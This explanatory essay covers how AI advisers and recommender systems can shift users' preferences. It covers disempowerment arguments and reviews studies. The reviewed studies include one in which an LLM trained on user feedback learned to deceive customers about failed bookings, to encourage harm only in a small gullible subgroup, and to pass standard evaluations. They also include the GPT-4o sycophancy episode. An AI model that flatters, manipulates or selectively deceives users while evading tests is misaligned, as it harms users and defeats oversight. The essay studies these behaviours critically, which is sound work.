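Ruth's sister has a reason to be careful when she gives advice, because she will hear about it for years if the advice is bad. An AI system has no such reason. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that AI systems have no authority, legal agency or self-interest in the usual sense, whereas people usually flatter each other within a social role, as an employee does with a boss.

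The company behind the assistant does have a reputation, and it could lose far more in a scandal than any friend could. But someone has to notice the bad advice first. Ruth's conversations are private, and in any one of them a slight push toward ambition would look like a reasonable opinion. Detecting it would require comparing thousands of conversations, which the company can do but Ruth's friends can't. This is an argument about incentives, and it would be weaker if outsiders regularly tested the assistant for such a push.

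Asking several people also makes each of them less decisive, provided they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each adviser's estimate of how well the job would suit Ruth has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. If she averages the estimates of n advisers:

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With five advisers whose errors are unrelated, the variance of the average opinion's error falls to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of, for illustration, 0.8, it falls only to 0.84σ², so five opinions are barely better than one. Ruth's friends share some errors because they have similar lives, and five conversations with the same model probably share more.

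The same reasoning applies to a whole population. A million people have different friends, whose biases partly cancel out. If they all use one model with a slight bias toward moving, and it changes the decision of one user in a hundred, 10,000 people who would otherwise have stayed will move.

### Duties that the law imposes

The law also protects a person's judgement. A doctor generally needs a patient's informed consent before treatment, which means the doctor must explain the important risks and reasonable alternatives and let the patient decide freely.

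The doctrine of undue influence lets a court cancel a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust. In English law, a court may presume such influence if one person trusted another and then made a deal with them that calls for an explanation. The other side can rebut this by showing that the person decided freely, often by proving that they had independent advice. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given her property to a religious sisterhood whose rules forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. She lost because she waited years after leaving to sue, but the Court of Appeal accepted that the doctrine covered her gifts, even though nobody had defrauded her.

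Cooling-off periods give people time to change their minds. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online and doorstep purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That would be long enough for some temporary preferences to fade. In Simon and colleagues' job experiments, students' ratings returned to about their original levels within a week.

These rules would not fit Ruth's situation well. Informed consent applies to a particular decision, such as an operation, but her assistant influences her over months of conversation, and there is no obvious point at which somebody should list the alternatives. Undue influence usually involves a person or organisation that gains from the deal, and the assistant's developer may gain nothing from her move. A cooling-off period works partly because the salesman leaves, but the assistant would still be there for all 14 days to answer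 any doubts she raised. A court could extend the old doctrines to some of these cases, particularly if the developer profited from the advice.

### When company makes judgement worse

A group can lead someone to deny what she sees. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight others who secretly worked for him. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone are wrong less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students tested gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of the rigged trials.

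Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment in Switzerland as part of a study with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. The rate was still 25% when they paid people for correct answers. In a version with political questions, 38% of answers conformed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that textbooks report only half of Asch's result, because people resisted on most of the trials in which the group gave a wrong answer. About a quarter of Asch's students never gave in. Of those who did, some decided that the group must be right, while others didn't want to spoil the results.

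Students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person answered truthfully. Errors also fell, to 9%, when another person disagreed with the majority by giving an answer that was even more wrong. So Ruth's sister may help her resist a group of ambitious colleagues even if her sister's advice is poor.

People also adopt their group's opinions without face-to-face pressure. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave American students with strong political views a made-up news report about a welfare policy. The policy was either more generous than any real programme, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month, or harsher than any, paying $250. According to the report, 95% of House Democrats supported the policy and only 10% of House Republicans did, or the reverse.

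| Average support, from 1 to 7 | Own party in favour | Own party against |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Whether the policy was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group. Nearly all the students remembered the details accurately, so inattention can't explain this. They said that the details (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) had shaped their views much more than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). The analysis covered only 72 people, chosen for their partisanship, so party cues probably matter less to most voters. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a newer study in which clear information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues, but encouraging people to think harder did not measurably weaken it.

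Because of this, a private conversation with an AI system could sometimes improve Ruth's judgement. She doesn't have to give her answer in front of other people, and the assistant can act as Asch's truthful ally. But AI-run accounts posing as people could also supply the majority in a group chat. Three opponents had about as much effect as fifteen in Asch's experiments, so a few such accounts might be enough to sway someone. Asch's students sat beside real people, so the effect may be weaker online.

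### The friend who would have objected

An assistant weakens these protections further if Ruth consults it instead of her sister. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI system. Those who used the agreeable one felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. They also expected it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

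A longer experiment assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI system, or to no AI. Those with a system talked with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the agreeable system were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. These effects are small, and people didn't spend less time with others. Ruth might see her sister just as often but no longer talk to her about the job.

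### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also bring disagreement into the open. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the Habermas Machine, a system designed to find common ground in a group. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

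People endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The system represented majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave minority views too much weight after the round of criticism. Whoever runs such a system chooses the voting rule, and so has some control over whose views count.

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 391 groups of three Americans who discussed a policy by text. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups then had better discussions than the writing groups (by 0.27 standard deviations)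 and the video groups (by 0.31). The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would suggest.

The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have favoured habits that people picked up from the chatbot, although the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand. People in the chatbot groups changed their opinions after talking to the chatbot, while people in the other groups changed theirs after talking to each other. Even a chatbot that only asks questions may therefore replace some of the influence people would otherwise have on one another.

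These tools still require people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as the main limit on AI mediation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but Ruth would no longer have to answer an objection herself, and Mercier and Sperber attribute much of the benefit to doing so.

### Institutions that need people

Courts, professional bodies and governments protect Ruth only as long as they have reason to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove much of that reason without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making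 things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force, which helps explain why many states extended schooling and political rights. The need for followers has also limited how harmful ideologies could become, because an ideology that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it.

If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. People then lose wages, and with them some of their influence as consumers, taxpayers and strikers. A loss in one area makes others more likely. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for rules that let them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could become effectively irreversible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that, at an earlier stage, people working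 with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even if the assistants distort the values behind the work.

States funded mainly by oil offer a partial comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that these states have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their citizens' work, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose government spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say, which suggests that people can be fairly well off and still lack political power. The argument about AI is mainly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe labour's share of the US economy as remarkably stable for over a century.

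In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that the argument needs either misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people want, or a small group of people who end up with the power. He argues that wages may disappear, but people will still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Owners with honest AI advisers would also see the danger coming. One reply is that ownership protects people only as far as the state is willing to enforce it, and the state is one of the institutions in question. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want, so wealthy owners could come to want things that weaken them. Davidson's objection is persuasive about people who own capital, but it doesn't help Ruth much if she owns none.

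Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because people would have to respond through the same institutions they were losing influence over. They disagree about how fast institutions would weaken compared with how fast people would notice, and neither side has measured either speed.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether losing influence would be so bad. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution, and most people don't regret it. But that power went to other people. The comparison works better for what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, than for absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

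Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies and changed their course, and he expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major conflict before it arrives. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the opposition Jedlička expects has its best chance early, before people's work has lost its value.

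## Why might an AI system learn to change what its users want?

An AI system could learn to change what its users want without anybody intending it. If developers reward a system for how users react over a long period, it can sometimes get more reward by making users easier to please than by serving the tastes they already have. Researchers call this an incentive, meaning only that the behaviour would raise the system's reward.

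### A reader who likes essays

Suppose a recommender system chooses what one reader sees each day, and its reward is the amount of attention she gives it. A day of essays earns 6 units. A day of short clips that provoke outrage earns 3. But five days of clips change her taste, and after that a day of clips earns 9. Over 30 days, the two strategies earn:

essays: 30 × 6 = 180

clips: 5 × 3 + 25 × 9 = 240

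A system that learns by trial and error to maximise its 30-day total will settle on clips if it tries them for long enough to discover their effect on the reader's taste. By her original taste, a day of clips is worth 3, so a month of them is worth 90, half as much as a month of essays. She may be content by the end of the month, and the company will see that her engagement has risen.

Changing the reader works like an investment. The system loses 3 units a day for five days and then gains 3 units a day for as long as the plan runs. Over H days, the strategies tie when:

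6H = 5 × 3 + 9 × (H − 5), which gives H = 10

A system that plans fewer than 10 days ahead therefore has no incentive to change her. With the same rewards, if changing her took k days, the system would need 2k days to earn as much total reward as it would by leaving her unchanged.

Developers can also make a system give less weight to future rewards by discounting, which means multiplying each day's reward by a factor γ for every day of delay. If the reader stays forever, changing her yields more discounted reward only when 3 + 6γ⁵ is greater than 6, so γ has to be above about 0.87. With γ at 0.85, which gives each day's reward 15% less weight than the day before, the system would stick to essays.

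A system with no incentive to change a user's taste would still follow it, so it would switch to showing her clips if a friend got her hooked on them. It could also narrow what she wants as a side effect of serving her. An incentive to change her taste gives the system a reason to do so even at a short-term loss. That incentive disappears if her new taste is no more profitable than the old one, or if the new taste fades quickly even while she keeps watching.

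### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually describe problems like this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a system moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. The rule that assigns the rewards stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let this rule change too. Their version has five parts:

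M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and each one, θ, has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state θ′, given their current states s and θ and the system's action a. A single action can therefore change both the world and how the person will judge it.

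A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model does not distinguish a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. For the essay reader, θ would be her taste, and the state of the world could include how many clips she has recently seen.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The system loses 100 units of reward the first time it shows them and gains 100 each time after that, so showing them yields a net gain over any period longer than two steps. Never showing Bob such material is best under his original reward function, but always showing it is best under his later one, so no strategy is best under both. The mathematics doesn't determine which reward function should count. With the same numbers but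 a different story, we might even approve of the influence.

They judge whether a system has influenced somebody by comparing how her reward function develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. They then prove a result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, influencing her is the best strategy over a long enough period. For the essay reader, the average is 9 units a day after the change and 6 without it. Low rewards in the first few days would only affect how long the period had to be.

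### Whose preferences should count?

One might hope to remove the incentive by judging the system according to the right preferences. For the essay reader, the three simplest choices give these totals over 30 days:

| Taste used to judge each day | Serving essays | Changing the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste that day | 180 | 240 |
| Her taste at the end | 180 | 270 |
| Her taste at the start | 180 | 90 |

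Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use the first rule, because they collect clicks as people make them. The second rule gives an even stronger incentive to change the reader. Once she has changed, she looks back and approves of the clips from the first five days too, so the system loses nothing by changing her. Training a language model on people's ratings resembles this second rule, since people rate a reply after reading it. A reply can score well by persuading the rater that it is good.

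Judging by the essay reader's initial taste protects her, but the same rule would fail other people. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system's best strategy would be to keep him one, and to draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

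Developers could instead make the system consider only its next reward. That rules out a 10-day plan, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site later, so only a system that ignores later rewards would learn to show it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods. A longer period can therefore remove the incentive to show clickbait while creating an incentive to change what users want.

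Two further proposals rely on the preferences a person would have developed without the system. The first uses those preferences to judge what the system does. Under this proposal, the system gets no credit for helping her develop better preferences than she would have had anyway, and it would still push the poet into poetry. The second lets the system maximise her satisfaction at each moment, but only in ways that don't change how her preferences develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only way to do that is to do nothing. Another option is to declare one set of preferences correct, such as those she would have without cognitive biases, but then somebody has to choose the set.

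The eighth proposal is Carroll and colleagues' own. It allows a strategy only if it scores at least as high as having no system under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed strategies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one of the person's possible selves without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues consider this too cautious, because in cases like Bob's it allows only inaction.

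For the essay reader, though, it may be too permissive. If she would otherwise have nothing to read, changing her would be allowed, because clips worth 3 units are better than nothing even by her original taste, and clips are the best option by her later taste. If she would otherwise read essays elsewhere worth 5 units a day, changing her would not be allowed. Whether the change is allowed therefore depends on what life would be like without the system, which is hard to know once most people use one.

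Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, even for someone who knows exactly how preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a wish about how one's own preferences should change, which is the starting point for proposals such as the limits on induced preference shifts in *Constructive Alignment* (2026).

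### Early simulations

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had earlier warned that recommender systems might learn to alter people's interests. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm would act on an incentive to do this. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, but also by making its users easier to predict or driving the unpredictable ones away.

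An incentive for a behaviour can be present, revealed or pursued, and the three are easily confused. It is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if a learner with enough ability and training would learn the behaviour, and pursued if the learner actually does it. Developers might hope to keep an incentive hidden by training a system only on its immediate reward.

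To test this, Krueger and colleagues had a simple program play a game against its own past choices. Cooperating took away half a point immediately and added one point on the next turn. A program trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and their basic learning algorithm behaved as expected. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this selection, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed.

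In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift faster and further. This happened only among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so less accurate systems seem not to have learned the strategy. Moving the systems between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news service.

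*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a case closer to that of the essay reader. The system recommended 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Seeing articles from the other side increased users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

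The system learned to use its first few recommendations to identify which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on, and later got more clicks by returning to the user's own side. It used this strategy on four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it loosely on studies of social media and stress that it is greatly simplified. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and exploit such an effect, but provides no evidence of how strong the effect is in people.

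By their definition, a system exploits its influence over users if it would have learned a different strategy in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users want. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but a company can't make it with real users, because what they see affects what they want.

### Learning whom to mislead

A language model can influence people in many more ways than a system that only chooses between three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same model also played the users, though GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the feedback in one of the four settings. The model they trained had already been through safety training and at first behaved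 well in nearly all conversations.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or be violent, and to agree with extreme political opinions. It also learned to tell customers that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. These behaviors please or deceive people but don't necessarily change what they want.

Two other results come closer to a preference shift. Some simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. Those who did had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly, so its influence raised its ratings one step later. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. In the other result, when the booking tool failed, the model sometimes tried to make customers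 want the trip less, for example by asking about the weather at their destination.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy clients gullible or overdependent, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else appropriately. Encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, but it could get high ratings from both groups by using cues in each client's information to distinguish them.

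This makes the behaviour hard to detect. After training with 2% gullible users, the model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then discouraged customers from booking at all more often, which would be harder for an outside judge to recognise as harmful.

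Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually anonymous to a model, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each of them as it can to users. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each user's preferences instead of an average. Gârbacea acknowledges that this creates a risk of manipulation, but considers it manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone. Developers would still have to check that a model keeps to those limits with its most susceptible users, and the standard tests in the 2% experiment could not show whether it did.

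### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, a similar kind of training contributed to a public failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

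OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes the company had made that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

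OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that a reward based on real users' reactions can help make a widely used model worse for them, even when a company is testing for other problems. It is weaker evidence that models learn to change what people want. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Flattery also earns a thumbs up immediately, so the model did not need any plan to change what people wanted.

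OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage empty flattery if people tire of it. But someone whose tastes have changed to suit the assistant may also report long-term satisfaction, as the essay reader would at the end of the month.

### Training on what real users like

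Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the hearts that people can add to replies from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, and combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, a moderate weight on hearts raised the rate by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%, to about 1.28 per thousand replies. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the heavier one.

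The heavily trained model also said "bye" more often. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it on every turn. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. We would expect this result from training on the reaction to a single reply, while a system planning to keep people talking would be unlikely to have learned it.

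*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a more direct attempt to increase engagement with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions of the model and tested each of the last eight against its predecessor on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The exception, the twelfth version, scored unusually well with the model that predicted users' preferences, but actual engagement fell because training had exploited errors in the predictions.

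Recommender systems also learn directly from users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests in which reinforcement learning on real feedback increased the time people spent in a video app by about 0.3% and their watch time by 0.6%. These gains are small but could add up over many rounds of training.

### Does training look far enough ahead?

The incentive in the reader example appears only after 10 days, while much of the training described here counts effects only one reply ahead. Williams and colleagues mostly looked one or two steps ahead. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. One signal Nie and colleagues used was whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes. At present, this kind of training therefore gives a chatbot little direct incentive to spend weeks reshaping somebody's tastes.

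But some influence brings rewards quickly, as the smoking advice did. Companies also select between versions of a model over longer periods than they use in training. In a seven-day test, a system that served the essay reader clips would score 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 33 units, compared with 42 for one that served essays. If her taste took two days to change instead of five, the clips would score 2 × 3 + 5 × 9 = 51. A company that kept the higher-scoring version would then be selecting for influence over her taste, even if it had trained each version only on single replies. Krueger and colleagues found this pattern when they repeatedly copied their best-performing programs.

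Companies also have commercial reasons to train systems on longer-term outcomes. Han and colleagues name retention (whether people keep coming back) as a possible future training signal. They warn that retention is hard to predict from individual replies, so an incentive to keep people for months may exist long before a system can learn how.

### Can the system find the strategy, and would it work on people?

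A system that has an incentive to change people may still be unable to do so. The recommender in the example can discover that changing the reader's taste works only if it goes through five poor days in a row and then links the later gains to what it did at the start. Real feedback is noisy, and the reader may leave. Her taste may also be much harder to change than the example assumes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the effect of a single conversation with GPT-4o on political attitudes had shrunk by more than half after a month.

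Users can also push back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who are tempted by one kind of content but get more out of another. They can teach an engagement-maximising system to show them the better kind by refusing the tempting kind often enough, though this means giving up some enjoyment now. In the model, this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the system's objective. A small button for signalling disinterest makes teaching the system much easier. But Shirali assumes that people's interests stay fixed during a session, so the model doesn't cover people whose tastes change while they are still teaching the system.

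The objection that AI systems lack the ability to change what users want is strong for today's methods but weakens as systems improve. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, only the better predictors caused extra drift. A system also doesn't need to change everyone, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit a very small group of users.

Most of the evidence that AI systems act on the incentive to change what users want comes from simulated users, whose weaknesses the researchers wrote themselves. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful responses, which is plausible given how many people like to hear that they are right. They also cite a study of real raters by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct. Both points support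 the claim that training can teach a model to exploit people's mistakes, but they don't show that it can teach a model to change what people want.

The tests on real users do not fill this gap, because the companies reported reactions and engagement. More heart reactions could mean that a model has become better at giving people what they already wanted, or that people have come to want what it gives them. To tell these apart, a company would have to ask the same people what they want twice, once before they start using the model and again some months later.

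## Can an assistant that only tries to help still narrow a person's goals?

Developers who reward an AI system for clicks or praise can give it an incentive to change its users. Mitelut and colleagues think people could lose goals even without such an incentive. They simulated an AI system that knew exactly what a person valued, had no aims of its own, and suggested whichever option was best for her. It also made that option very slightly more valuable each time. The simulated person began with several options, but by the end she chose one of them nearly every time.

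They also proposed a formula that should prevent this. The formula shows more precisely than their verbal definition what they think an AI system should protect.

### Adding up a person's goals

The formula begins with a person's total agency at time t:

Fₜ = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(gₖ, t)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the goals open to her, and f(gᵢ, t) is how much goal gᵢ contributes to her agency at time t. Only goals that serve her well-being count, so a smoker who quits doesn't necessarily lose agency.

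When the system takes an action a, some goals gain value and others lose it. The new total includes a weight for each goal:

K′(Fₜ, a) = U₁(a) × f(g₁, t+1) + … + Uₖ(a) × f(gₖ, t+1)

The weight Uᵢ(a) is 1 if goal i keeps or gains value. If the goal loses value, the weight is ζᵢ (the Greek letter zeta), which acts as the penalty. An action may affect many people, so the final version, Kʷ, adds up the same weighted values for everyone affected. The system then chooses the action with the highest score:

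score = E(H(a), I) + Kʷ(Fₜ, a)

E(H(a), I) is the system's estimate of H(a), the rating the user would give action a, given her intent, I. A purely intent-aligned system would use only this first term. Mitelut and colleagues write the whole expression as something to minimise, but they describe it as maximising value, and minimising it would favour the actions that the penalty is meant to discourage.

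Suppose Ruth's career and her closeness to her sister each contribute 10 units to her agency. Taking the job would raise the first to 16 and lower the second to 7. Without a penalty, her total would rise from 20 to 23. With ζ = 0.5, the lowered contribution would be multiplied by 0.5, so her total would fall to 16 + 0.5 × 7 = 19.5. The system would then recommend the job only if her approval of taking it exceeded her approval of staying by more than half a unit.

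The penalty works only if ζ is less than 1. With ζ = 2, weakening her tie to her sister would raise the total to 30. Mitelut and colleagues give no value for ζ in the paper, but they say in their LessWrong summary that it can be anything, including minus infinity if no loss is acceptable.

Negative values of ζ cause a different problem, because the weight multiplies what is left of a goal instead of what the person has lost. With ζ = −1, the move gives 16 − 7 = 9. If the move ended Ruth's relationship with her sister, nothing would be left to multiply and the total would be 16. The system would therefore score ending the relationship higher than weakening it. Values between 0 and 1 put these outcomes in the right order, but they add no extra penalty for losing a goal completely. Subtracting a multiple of the loss would be better. If the system subtracted twice the loss, weakening the relationship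 would give 23 − 6 = 17, and ending it would give 16 − 20 = −4.

Adding the two terms also fits badly with the proposal's aim. Mitelut and colleagues describe agency as separate from reward and not in competition with it, but in a sum, enough approval can make up for any finite loss of agency. An absolute ban on losses would keep them separate, but it would be useless to Ruth because both of her options violate it. Taking the job weakens one goal, and letting the offer lapse weakens another.

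The later conference version, *Position* (2024), is more cautious. Its abstract says only that preserving agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for", though its full title says AI systems must optimise for it.

### The three simulations

In the first simulation, a person could choose among four options with different payoffs. An AI system watched the results and estimated which option was best. These are the averages from ten runs of 10,000 steps:

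| Payoff | Chance of receiving it | Average payoff | How often the system ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

All four options are equally good in the long run, so the differences in the last column probably come from luck. Somebody who has tried the 100-point option 50 times has a 61% chance of having won nothing, in which case the option will look worthless. After a win, it will look far better than the others. The system therefore ranks one option highest at any given moment, even when the person has no reason to prefer any of them.

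In the second simulation, the values of the four options drifted up and down at random, as people's circumstances and tastes do, and the person kept using all four.

The third simulation added the nudge. The system identified the current best option and raised its value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. One option came to provide nearly all of the person's reward, and she earned much more in total than she would have without the AI system. Anyone who judged the system by her rewards would have concluded that it was helping her.

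Mitelut and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the system kept a frozen record of the person's initial values, an idea other researchers had suggested for recommender systems that spread polarising content. One option still came to dominate, much as before. This is probably because freezing the record stops the system from following the person's changing values but doesn't stop it from pushing the person towards an option. It may even push more consistently, because the option it favours never changes.

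Freezing also has drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a model in which people become worse off the more strongly an AI system is tied to their past preferences. Freezing gives all the weight to their past selves and none to their future selves. The move might change Ruth's values in ways that neither she nor the assistant can foresee, and a frozen assistant would keep advising her based on her old values. In the model, faster updating can partly offset the harm of relying on past preferences. But an assistant that quickly adopts Ruth's new values will also adopt any changes to them that it has caused.

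The other remedy, a hard limit on how much the system could influence the person's values, did preserve her choices. This is expected, because the limit restricts the only thing in the simulation that favours one option over time. In real life, somebody would first have to measure the influence, for example by comparing a person's preferences with those they would have developed under some baseline, as *Constructive Alignment* proposes.

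### Why a small nudge can win

Random changes partly cancel out, but nudges in the same direction add up. Suppose Ruth's liking for ambitious jobs changes at random each day, with a standard deviation of s. After n days, the random changes will typically have moved it by about s × √n. If the assistant also adds a nudge of d every day, the nudges will have moved it by n × d. The two are equal when:

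n × d = s × √n, which gives n = (s / d)²

If s is 1 point and d is 0.05, the nudges catch up after 400 days:

| Days | Total from nudges | Typical random movement | Chance that her liking has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 98% |

Without the nudges, the chance would stay at 50%. Ruth would find the nudges very hard to notice, because each day's random change is usually much larger than that day's nudge.

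However, this doesn't fully explain the third simulation. If the random influence has a standard deviation 200 times the size of the nudge, the nudges need 200² = 40,000 steps to catch up, and each run lasted only 10,000. The factor of 200 might instead compare the nudge with the largest possible random change. If all changes up to that size were equally likely, the nudges would need about 13,300 steps, which is still too many.

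Something else must have helped one option to dominate. The simulated system favours whichever option is ahead, so an option that gets ahead by luck also gets the next nudge. The rule that turns values into choices could matter too, since under some rules the person chooses an option much more often when its value is only slightly higher. Mitelut and colleagues built both features into the simulation, and other researchers could reasonably have built it differently.

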